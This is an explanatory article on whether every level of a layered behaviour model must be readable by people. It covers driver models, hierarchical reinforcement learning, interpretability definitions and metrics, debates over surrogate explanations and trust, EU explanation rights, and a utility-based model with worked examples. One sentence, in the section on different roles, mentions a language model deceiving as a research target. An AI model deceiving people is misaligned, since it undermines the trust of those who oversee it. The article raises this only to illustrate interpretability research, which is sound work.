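# Must every level of a behaviour model be readable by people?

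## What are the levels of a behaviour model, and what makes a level readable?

A behaviour model is a learned model that predicts or produces the actions of a person, an animal, a robot or a software agent. Some are short formulas and some are large neural networks. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares models of human drivers, including car-following formulas whose parameters the researchers fitted to recorded traffic and networks that turn the observed driving state directly into a control action. A person can work through such a formula by hand, but not through a network with many thousands of weights, even though its inputs and outputs are visible.

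Many behaviour models have more than one level. A level is a stage of the model that uses another stage's results or directs that stage. A level is readable if a person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs by inspecting it directly, and opaque if not. A model can have both readable and opaque levels, and researchers disagree about which levels people need to be able to read.

### A driver in three levels

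Driving is a convenient example because people have long described it in levels. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into strategic, tactical and operational levels, and many driver models still use these levels. The timescales below come from *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020).

| Level | Takes in | Gives out | Timescale |
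|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Destination, road network | Route and general speed | Minutes or hours |
| Tactical | Route, surrounding vehicles | Manoeuvre, such as a lane change | Seconds |
| Operational | Manoeuvre, position in the lane | Steering angle, pedal movements | Hundreds of milliseconds |

Automated vehicles have much the same chain. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes one version, in which a route planner passes its plan to a behaviour planner. The behaviour planner sets manoeuvres for a trajectory planner, which passes its output to the vehicle's controller.

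Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture*, built a working model of the lower two levels for a driver on a multilane American highway. The tactical level is a short set of rules for choosing a lane. A car in the right-hand lane should pull out to pass if it is less than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. A car in the left-hand lane should move back unless there is a vehicle in front of it there. Either move has to wait if another vehicle in the destination lane is within 40 metres.

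The operational level takes in that lane and two visual angles. One is the direction to a near point, in the middle of the lane 10 metres ahead. The other is the direction to a far point, such as the vanishing point of a straight road or the car in front. With Salvucci's constants, the change in steering angle at each update is

$$\Delta\varphi = 16\,\Delta\theta_{\text{far}} + 4\,\Delta\theta_{\text{near}} + 3\,\theta_{\text{near}}\,\Delta t$$

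The first two terms steady the car when either point drifts across the field of view, and the last steers it towards the middle of the lane. Suppose the car runs parallel to the lane but slightly off centre, so that the near point stays at 0.02 radians. The first two terms are then zero, and over an update of 0.15 seconds the steering angle changes by 3 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.009. To change lanes, the model uses the same formula with the near and far points of the new lane, and a cap on the last term keeps the car from swerving. The tactical level therefore directs the operational level through a single choice of lane, which people can name.

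### Three meanings of "level"

The levels in this driver model are stages inside the model. Much of the research on such stages comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find a policy that yields as much reward as possible over time. Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a hierarchical policy usually has two levels: a low-level policy for each sub-task, and a high-level policy that chooses among the low-level ones. The low-level policies are also called skills or options, and the high-level policy is also called the meta-policy.

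Designs differ in how long a choice lasts. In the driving agent of *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), the upper policy picks a manoeuvre, which then supplies speed and lateral targets until it ends. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), the meta-policy makes a new choice at every time step. Someone reading the first kind of agent has to know when a manoeuvre ends as well as when it starts. Stages can also be linked without one controlling another. In the stacked blocks of a neural network, each block passes its results to the next.

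Statisticians use "level" for something else, namely groupings in the data, such as individuals within groups. Salvucci gave every driver the same constants and left differences between drivers for later work. A model with grouped data could instead give driver *j* a personal threshold for overtaking,

$$h_j = \mu + u_j$$

where μ is the average for all drivers and $u_j$ is that driver's departure from it. If the average is 2.0 seconds, a driver who tolerates a gap of 1.4 seconds has a departure of −0.6. Reading the upper level here means understanding the average and the spread of a population, and reading the lower one means understanding a particular driver. Neither gives orders to the other.

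Groups can also have regularities that no isolated member displays. Birds in a flock steer towards the average heading of their neighbours, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) say in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that nobody could find this rule by studying one bird. Each bird follows the rule, but the rule refers to other birds, so an observer has to watch several together to see it. A relational model is stated in terms of individuals and the relations between them.

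In neuroscience and cognitive science, levels are often different descriptions of the same system rather than parts that could be removed from it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which He et al. illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents them in some notation, such as decimal, and adds the least significant digits first, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps.

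Each stage of the driver model has all three descriptions. For the operational stage, the computational description is "keep the car in the middle of its lane", the algorithmic one is the steering formula, and the implementation is the program and the processor that run it. Confusing stages with descriptions leads to exaggerated claims of readability. In the system of Emunds and colleagues, the reward function of each skill is ordinary program code, so people can read it and know what the skill is for. But the network that picks the skill's actions is opaque, so people understand this lower stage only at Marr's computational level.

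### What makes a level readable

The usual starting point is Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who separated three senses in which a model can be transparent.

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
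- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

Salvucci's steering formula does well on the first two senses. One update takes a few multiplications, and each constant has a plain meaning, such as how strongly the driver reacts when the far point drifts. The formula does badly on the third sense because Salvucci chose the constants by trying reasonable values, comparing the results with human driving and revising, which cannot rule out a different set that fits equally well. Only the first two senses matter for following how a level's inputs lead to its outputs, since the third concerns how the level was developed.

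Lipton thought no type of model is readable by nature. A long rule list or a deep decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The intuitive meaning of a coefficient can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

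More recent work has tried to put the idea in a formula. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call a model readable if its prediction can take the form

$$\hat{y} = g(\hat{\pi}(x), z)$$

Here *x* is the input, *z* is a set of fully interpretable features, $\hat{\pi}(x)$ assigns a weight to each feature, and *g* is a simple function that combines them. A linear model qualifies because its weights are fixed and *g* adds up the weighted features. Lobet and Chiaromonte's design keeps the sum but uses a neural network to set new weights for every input. For the driver, this would mean a steering formula with the same three terms, but with constants that a network computes afresh from each camera image. A person could see how the three terms add up to a turn of the wheel, but wouldn't know why the first constant had changed from 16 to 9.

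So a model can meet this definition while one of its stages stays opaque. The form also doesn't guarantee that the weights mean anything. In a test on images of simple shapes, one version of Lobet and Chiaromonte's network classified accurately, but its weights identified the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The other versions, which used a more suitable component to produce the weights, did much better.

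Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, set a much stricter standard. They treat the model and the human mind as systems that each pass through a series of intermediate results. The model is interpretable on a given input if every one of its intermediate results lies within a small distance δ of a result in some human process for the same input, in the same order. If this holds for practically all inputs, the model is "completely human-interpretable". A concept bottleneck, a middle level forced to consist of named concepts, does not meet this standard because it makes only one layer readable. Nobody can write down the human process, as Pan and Zhang acknowledge, and in practice they train a network layer by layer and ask a user which of its features are meaningful. That tests whether a person can name the parts, which is closer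 to Lipton's decomposability than to their own definition.

Other definitions specify the reader. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a model is interpretable to a user to the extent that the user's inferences and the model's agree once translated into each other's terms. A model can therefore be partly interpretable, or interpretable to an engineer but not to a passenger. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) includes a simpler condition, that the user can correctly predict the outputs. That condition alone seems too weak to make a level readable, because a regular passenger may predict every lane change without knowing the rule behind any of them. There is no agreed definition yet, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes the formal conditions as an open question.

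In all these senses of readability, people read the model itself. The alternative is to explain an opaque model after training, which leaves its predictive performance intact. A researcher can fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, or train a second model to produce explanations in words. Lipton describes a game-playing agent whose companion model learned to produce such explanations from those given by human players. But an explanation can resemble a human player's without describing what the agent computed.

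Among work on interpretable policies, Saulières's survey lists 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate. Hierarchical policies are the largest group among the 54, with 20 papers, though only 12 of those focus on interpretability. Researchers originally developed hierarchies to improve performance, and a hierarchy is not readable merely because it has levels.

### How to count readability

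Experiments with human readers are expensive, so researchers often count features of the model instead. Emunds and colleagues use three measures, which they work out for a meta-policy in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. It has four rules:

1. If oxygen is low or all divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
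4. Otherwise, fight.

The number of rules is 4. Their total length is the number of conditions they contain, 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. The third measure is the average number of checks per decision,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

where *K* is the number of possible paths through the rules and $C_k$ is the number of conditions checked on path *k*. If oxygen is low, rule 1 applies after one check. To reach rule 2, both conditions of rule 1 must fail, which makes three checks with the one for the enemy. Rules 3 and 4 each take four. The average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.

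This average treats all four paths as equally common. If the submarine spent 90 per cent of its time on the last two paths, divided evenly, and the rest on the first two, the average would be 3.8. The average also counts surfacing as one check, although surfacing because the divers are all on board takes two checks.

Emunds and colleagues compare these numbers with those for NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose single moves in the same game. NUDGE needs 16 rules with 46 conditions, and 23.56 checks per decision. The difference is large, but NUDGE's rules are a whole policy, while the four rules are only the upper level of one, and their count leaves out the neural skills beneath them. Emunds and colleagues did not test whether people understood either set of rules.

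Different counts can also lead to different conclusions about readability. A balanced decision tree with 64 end points takes only six checks per decision, but a person who wants to know the whole tree has to read 63 questions. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrote policies as plain step-by-step programs, so that no calculation stayed hidden inside a software library, and measured the time per decision and the size of each program. Decision trees were more readable than neural networks when judged by time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. The appropriate measure depends on whether the reader wants to check one decision or know the whole policy.

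### Four patterns for two levels

With two levels, each either readable or opaque, there are four possible patterns.

| Upper level | Lower level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Salvucci: lane-change rules above a steering formula |
| Readable | Opaque | Emunds and colleagues, symbolic version: written rules above neural skills |
| Opaque | Readable | A neural network choosing among small readable programs |
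| Opaque | Opaque | Emunds and colleagues, neural version: a learned meta-policy above neural skills |

The pattern with only the lower level readable is the least familiar. Kohler and colleagues hint at it when they suggest using their readable policies as the skills of a hierarchical agent. With a driver model of this kind, an engineer could check how the car changes lanes, but not why it changed lanes at a particular moment. Even in the neural version, where both levels are opaque, an observer can see which skill is active at any moment, but not why it was chosen.

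Real systems can also fall between the patterns. Emunds and colleagues built a third version in which written rules determine which skills are allowed and a learned network picks among them. When only one skill is allowed, a person can read the choice from the rules. When an enemy is near and a diver is within reach, the rules allow both fighting and rescuing, and the network chooses between them.

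## Why might every level need to be readable, and why might some not?

If a driver model has written lane-change rules above a neural steering network, people can read why it changes lanes but not how it steers. Some researchers would object to the opaque network, particularly where lives depend on it. Others would answer that passengers already trust human drivers, who can't explain how they steer either. Much of the disagreement comes from what people want to do with a model, which may be to rely on an explanation, find a fault, contest a decision or decide whether to get into the car.

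### Explanations that skip a level

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of fitting a surrogate to an opaque model and calling the surrogate an explanation. Her concern is with decisions such as bail and medical treatment, but the argument also applies to a single opaque level:

1. If a surrogate matched the opaque level everywhere, people could use the surrogate and discard the level.
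2. A surrogate that people keep alongside the level must therefore be wrong about it somewhere.
3. People cannot tell in which cases it is wrong.
4. So where a lot depends on the decision, the level itself should be readable.

Suppose a network chooses the lane, and a surrogate agrees with 90 per cent of its choices. One choice in ten then gets a wrong explanation, which looks like the correct ones. The problem grows with the number of opaque levels. If three levels each have a surrogate that is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole account is right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

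A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar features, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a surrogate for a neural-network driver model might attribute overtaking to the vehicle ahead being a lorry, when the network responds only to the vehicle's speed and lorries tend to be slow.

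People also need to know what a level leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. Engineers can have the same problem with two levels of a driver model. If they add an upper-level rule to keep a longer gap in rain, without knowing whether the level below already slows down in rain, the car may adjust for rain twice.

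The best reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The network receives no information about the colour of other cars" is true and much shorter than a full description of the network. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, defends LIME on related grounds. LIME fits a simple linear model around one decision and lists the few inputs that mattered most. For a diagnosis of flu, the list might contain sneezing and headache. Creel grants that the diagnostic system never builds such a linear model, but doctors can still use the list. An odd item on it, such as a toe injury treated as evidence of short sight, can expose a false correlation.

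This reply shows that people can say something true about an opaque level. It is a weaker defence of LIME, because LIME's list comes from a fitted approximation and could be wrong. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which would at least stop people from mistaking them for the model's own procedure.

### Faults, disputes and repairs

A second reason to read every level is that a model can perform well in tests and still have a dangerous fault. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It added up a separate curve for each feature and a further term for some pairs of features:

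$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The model had 56 such components, and people could inspect each one as a graph. The graph for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, although doctors would expect the opposite. The researchers concluded that asthma patients in the data had died less often because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have put these patients in danger. The model was highly accurate on the test data, which contained the same pattern. Once people saw the fault, they could set the asthma term to zero, or add a feature for recent visits to a lung specialist and retrain the model.

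Any level that learns from data can pick up faults from it. A braking skill trained on recorded traffic might learn that cyclists need little room, because the recorded drivers had already slowed down for them. Someone who read only the lane-change rules above that skill would not discover this. People should therefore be able to read every learned level, since tests can leave out the same situations as the training data.

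However, people can find faults without reading a level, and can miss them when they do read it. Creel describes how Google researchers examined an image-recognition network by generating pictures that it classed strongly as dumbbells. The pictures included arms, so the researchers could tell, without interpreting the network's weights, that it had learned to treat the arm as part of the dumbbell. Two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB, contained coding errors that their users missed until scientists ran the same calculation in both and compared the results. Reading a level improves the chances of finding a fault, especially one that the test data share, but testing is still necessary.

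A related argument is that people need to be able to read a model to dispute its decisions. A rejected loan applicant may want to contest a false premise, as Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, but must first find out what the premise was. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, which staff enter from a survey. At the error rate Rudin considers, 1 per cent per entry, about 73 per cent of surveys with 130 entries would contain a mistake if errors were independent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant who sees only the final score can't find the mistake. In a model with several levels, the mistake could also be in an intermediate result or in the rule that uses it, so the defendant seems to need access to every level.

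But people can often locate a fault without reading the inside of each level. If a car drifts out of its lane and a log records the chosen lane, the position of the near point and the steering angle, an investigator can see which stage received good inputs and gave a bad output. Engineers can then replace or retrain that stage without reading its inside. Creel says researchers usually repair networks like the dumbbell classifier this way, for example by adding pictures of dumbbells without arms to the training data.

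This works only if the levels have clear boundaries. Climate models consist of many sub-models, which programmers join with "kludges", local patches that make the whole model run but have no basis in theory. As kludges accumulate, it gets harder to tell which sub-model is responsible for a success or a failure. The need to settle disputes and make repairs is therefore a better argument for readable boundaries between levels than for readable interiors.

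### Reasons without neurons

People do not hold one another to such high standards. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, and nobody asks what the judge's neurons were doing. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions face an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument, which he sets out roughly as follows:

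1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.
3. The complaint is therefore a mistake.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people are often wrong about why they decided something and make up reasons afterwards. They then borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the system, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her beliefs and desires explain her choice well enough. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions to take a similar form. For instance, a driver who misses the cheapest insurance rate could learn that driving less at night would have been enough to get it.

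In a model with several levels, the upper level may need to be readable, while the lower ones may not. Similarly, a human driver can say "I moved left to pass the lorry" but can't describe how the brain controlled the hands.

The most serious objection is that engineers can inspect and change the design of a machine, while nobody can do the same with a brain. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX used a single sensor to adjust the angle of the aircraft, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. We could describe this by saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it, but that explanation omits the reliance on one sensor, which is what the engineers needed to change. Engineers are also responsible for a machine's design because they choose it, whereas nobody is responsible in that way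 for the design of a colleague's brain.

An honest explanation in terms of beliefs may also be impossible. A network may rely on some arithmetical combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing a person could believe. Someone could invent a plausible reason for the choice, but it would not describe how the network made it. Human explanations have the same weakness because, as Lipton observed, people may decide by one process and explain by another. They are therefore a poor model for anyone who wants faithful explanations.

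Defenders of a single standard can answer that people also turn to mechanisms when something goes wrong with a person. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout insults, doctors attribute the shouting to the disorder, not to a desire to offend. On this view, reasons are enough for both people and machines in normal operation, and mechanisms matter after a malfunction. This seems right, but it requires that somebody be able to examine a machine's lower levels after it fails. The second premise is also weak. Even if machines are no more opaque than people, it's still worth making them more readable where that takes little effort. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that stricter standards would probably be justified for machines that became far more accurate and less biased than people.

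### Levels that hardly affect each other

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, gave a different reason for studying one level at a time. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, he argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms.

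Suppose there are two rooms, A and B. Room A contains cubicles 1 and 2, and room B contains cubicles 3 and 4. Each cubicle exchanges heat with its neighbour in the same room at rate *k*, and with one cubicle across the thick wall at a much lower rate ε. The temperature of cubicle 1 then changes according to

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = k(T_2 - T_1) + \varepsilon(T_3 - T_1)$$

Averaging this with the matching equation for cubicle 2 cancels the terms in *k* and leaves an equation for the average temperature of room A:

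$$\frac{d\bar{T}_A}{dt} = \varepsilon(\bar{T}_B - \bar{T}_A)$$

The individual cubicles have dropped out. If *k* is 0.1 per minute and ε is 0.001, a difference between two cubicles in a room halves in about three and a half minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes almost six hours to halve. An observer can therefore study one room and ignore the other over a few minutes, and needs only the two averages over a day.

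Simon argues that a level can be left unread in a nearly decomposable system, because one level depends on another only through a summary of it. A person who knows the summary can understand the first level without reading the second. Salvucci's driver model roughly fits this description. Its steering corrections take fractions of a second and its lane choices last for seconds, so someone reading the lane-change rules can usually assume that the car will reach the chosen lane.

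A learned model may not be nearly decomposable, or may be so only under some conditions. On ice, the car may take much longer to reach the new lane, or never reach it. Whether a lane change is wise then depends on details of the steering, and someone who knows only the upper level will make bad predictions. Neural networks are a harder case still. Creel points out that a person could trace the simple calculation each neuron does in a small network without learning why the network classifies images correctly. So before people ignore a level, somebody has to check how strongly it affects the others, and there are formal conditions for this.

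### Trust without reading

Many organisations treat readability as a requirement for trust. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, disagrees. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, but gradually learn to trust the device. Shen defines trust in terms of a contract, which specifies the tasks a model should do, the kind of data it will meet and what counts as success. A person's trust in model *f* is then an estimated probability,

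$$P(S(f) = 1 \mid B)$$

where *S*(*f*) is 1 if the model fulfils the contract and *B* is the evidence about its behaviour.

Shen also ranks how much access people have to a model. He calls the ranks "levels", but they are called "rungs" here to avoid confusion with the levels inside a model.

| Rung | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the person doesn't know that the model exists |
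| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run the model at will and see how it works |

A person on rung 2 can test the model on any task and any data in the contract. Shen concludes that such testing is enough to evaluate trust, so seeing inside the model is unnecessary. He adds that seeing inside is not enough for complex models. Software engineers test large programs even when they can read all the code, and nobody can determine the behaviour of some programs without running them.

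If this is correct, passengers could reasonably trust a driver model in which every level is opaque. But the conclusion relies on having suitable test data, and detecting rare failures takes a lot of it. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one lane change in 100,000 goes wrong, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 lane changes without a failure, because 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. These lane changes must resemble the ones the car will make on the road, and the manufacturer would have to test again after retraining the model.

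Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that people who can see inside a model may need little or no data. Looking inside a model is most useful for showing that it is bad. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture, people can conclude that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. Showing by inspection that a model will do well is harder. Shen's account also concerns only whether a model will do what people want. A rejected loan applicant may accept that the bank's model is reliable and still want to know whether it made a mistake in their case.

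### Different people need different levels

These arguments conflict less if people with different roles don't all need to read the same levels. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all its relevant elements. Zednik counts an element as relevant if the person can cite it to explain what the system did. He distinguishes six roles, using the example of software that assesses loan applications.

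| Role | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller who enters the applicant's data and receives the result |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan |
| Decision-subject | Applicant |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower whose records the software learned from |
| Creator | Engineer who builds or maintains the software |
| Examiner | Auditor or regulator |

Zednik matches these roles to questions from Marr's three levels: what the system does and why (computational), how it does it (algorithmic), and where in the hardware or network it happens (implementation). The teller has to know what kind of information goes into each field and which output to pass on, while an engineer has to know which internal variables turn the inputs into the output and how to change them. Zednik argues that for many other people, the internal parameters are the wrong kind of explanation.

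People can have questions about any stage of a behaviour model. A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes needs a computational description of the tactical stage. A mechanic investigating jerky steering needs to know the algorithm of the operational stage. He et al. argue that a complete understanding needs all of Marr's levels. To understand deception by a language model, for example, researchers would need to find out what purpose it serves, what steps produce it and which parts of the network carry them out. But they accept that a single study may not be able to cover all three levels. A complete understanding can also be divided among several people.

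Creel divides transparency by what a person knows about a computation. Her three forms would apply to Salvucci's driver as follows.

| Form | What a person knows | Example in the driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program follows | The lane-change rules and the steering formula |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | The parts of the program and how they interact |
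| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | The inputs and calculations on one trip |

A person can know one of these without knowing another. A programmer may know the steering formula but not that a library function calculates part of it in an unexpected way. Someone may understand both the formula and the code but not know that a faulty sensor supplied the wrong angle yesterday. Creel's own example of a run problem is telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, which people could not discover from the algorithm or the code. She concludes that people need all three forms to remove opacity as far as possible, but that one can be enough for a particular purpose.

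Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, apply a similar idea to belief-desire-intention agents. Programmers give these agents explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and the software logs every change to them. Yan and colleagues propose three accounts of the same log. If the agent controls the heating in a building, these might read as follows:

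- Implementation level, for developers: the agent received a temperature reading, added a belief, selected a plan and created an intention.
- Knowledge level, for designers: "I believe that the room is cold. I committed to my desire to warm it, and it became an intention."
- Domain level, for users: the room was cold, so the heating came on.

Each account is meant to be complete enough that its readers don't have to consult the others. The higher accounts build on the lower ones, and Yan and colleagues use rules to turn patterns of technical events into events at the knowledge level. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because a developer can trace a statement about an intention back to the events in the log, whereas a fitted surrogate only imitates outputs. But this method works because the agent already has beliefs and plans. A log of activity in a neural skill contains neither, so a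 simple account of it would again require an approximation.

### What European law requires

Credit scoring shows how the law deals with these choices. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this requirement in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

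The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. In Creel's terms, the customer gets functional transparency and some run transparency for her own case, but not structural transparency. The requirement to describe what the company actually did seems hard to meet with a surrogate that reaches similar scores from different features.

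If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore see levels of the model that the customer can't.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from an organisation, such as a bank, that uses an AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring but not driving cars. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law does not already provide the right.

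Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those listed in Annex III. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal would postpone, but it relies on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems.

Article 86 mainly applies to a level above the model, where employees combine a score with other information to make a decision. A bank could comply while its scoring network stayed opaque, as long as it could truthfully state the main elements of the decision. If the score was one of them, the bank might also have to explain what the score was based on.

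## How can a model be built so that every level can be read?

Designers can avoid opaque levels by building each level from parts that people can read. *Behavior Learning* (Ma, Liang and Li, 2026) builds every level from short formulas, each of which describes somebody pursuing a goal within limits. One formula can be a complete behaviour model, or several can be stacked so that each level uses the results of the level below.

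### Goals and limits

The formula comes from economics, where a utility maximisation problem describes a choice. In situation *x*, a person picks the option *y* that solves

$$\max_y\; U(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0,\;\; T(x,y) = 0$$

The objective *U* measures how much the person wants an option. The inequality constraint *C* sets a limit, such as a budget, and the equality constraint *T* sets a condition that the option must meet exactly. For a driver choosing a speed, *U* could be the benefit of arriving sooner, *C* the excess over the speed limit and *T* the difference from the speed of the surrounding traffic.

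A behaviour model has to work back from recorded choices to the problem that would explain them, which researchers call inverse optimisation. An economist would normally go the other way, writing down the problem and working out the choice. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021) draws this distinction for sequences of decisions, where the forward problem sets a standard for how to act and the inverse problem describes how somebody does act. Many earlier inverse methods fix half of the problem in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning typically takes the constraints as given and learns the reward, while a related method does the reverse. Ma, Liang and Li's method learns the objective and the constraints together.

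### One block by hand

To make the problem learnable, they replace the strict constraints with penalties. The result is a block:

$$B(x,y) = \lambda_0 \tanh(U) - \lambda_1 \max(0, C) - \lambda_2 |T|$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so each further gain in utility counts for less. The second term, a ReLU, is zero while the person stays within the limit and grows with any excess. The third term penalises a departure in either direction. Training sets the coefficients inside *U*, *C* and *T* and the weights λ, which cannot be negative.

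A Gibbs distribution then turns the block's value for each option into a probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{B(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{B(x,y')/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how erratic the choices are. At a very low temperature, the model almost always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h, traffic is moving at 90 km/h, and the driver considers three speeds. Let *U* = (*y* − 80)/20, *C* = (*y* − 100)/10 and *T* = (*y* − 90)/10. Their weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1.

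| Speed (km/h) | Objective | Penalty for exceeding the limit | Penalty for leaving the traffic's speed | Block value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 41.1% |
| 100 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 45.4% |
| 110 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 13.5% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the driver would choose 100 km/h about 73 per cent of the time and almost never choose 110. A reader can also work out that if the traffic sped up to 100 km/h, the probability of choosing 100 would rise from 45 to 61 per cent at the original temperature. This small block meets both of Lipton's relevant conditions, since a person can work through the whole calculation and each part has a meaning.

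The driver sometimes speeds because a penalty discourages speeding but doesn't prevent it. Ma, Liang and Li prove that, under certain technical conditions, large enough penalty weights exist to make the best permitted choice also the best choice under penalties, at least compared with nearby options. Training isn't guaranteed to find weights that large. In a separate test of how closely a penalty could enforce a rule, the model had to produce 64 numbers whose squares had the same sum as those of the 64 input numbers. With a penalty weight of 25 and a temperature of about 0.01, the error was within 0.01.

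They also prove that blocks can approximate practically any smooth pattern of choices. The proof is less reassuring about readability, because it sets both penalty weights to zero and adds up as many tanh terms as necessary, which makes the block an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. The driver's block is readable because it has only a few terms with plain meanings, and a designer can lose that readability by adding more.

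### Reading the Boston housing market

The main worked example uses the Boston housing dataset, which lists the median house price in each neighbourhood with features such as crime, pollution and the average number of rooms. Ma, Liang and Li trained three models to predict the price. The simplest is a single block whose objective, inequality term and equality term are quadratic polynomials. The largest terms in the objective are

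$$U \approx -0.56P^2 - 0.60R + 0.57RP$$

where *P* is the price and *R* is the number of rooms, both in the model's units. A small rise in price changes this by −1.12*P* + 0.57*R* per unit. At *P* = 1, that is −1.12 if *R* is 0 and +0.02 if *R* is 2, so a higher price stops being a drawback when the houses have many rooms.

Ma, Liang and Li describe the block as a "representative buyer". They read the inequality term, in which the share of lower-income residents is prominent, as a budget, and the equality term as the buyer's beliefs. Crime appears only in the equality term, and they suggest that buyers see it as something that influences other people's behaviour rather than their own preferences.

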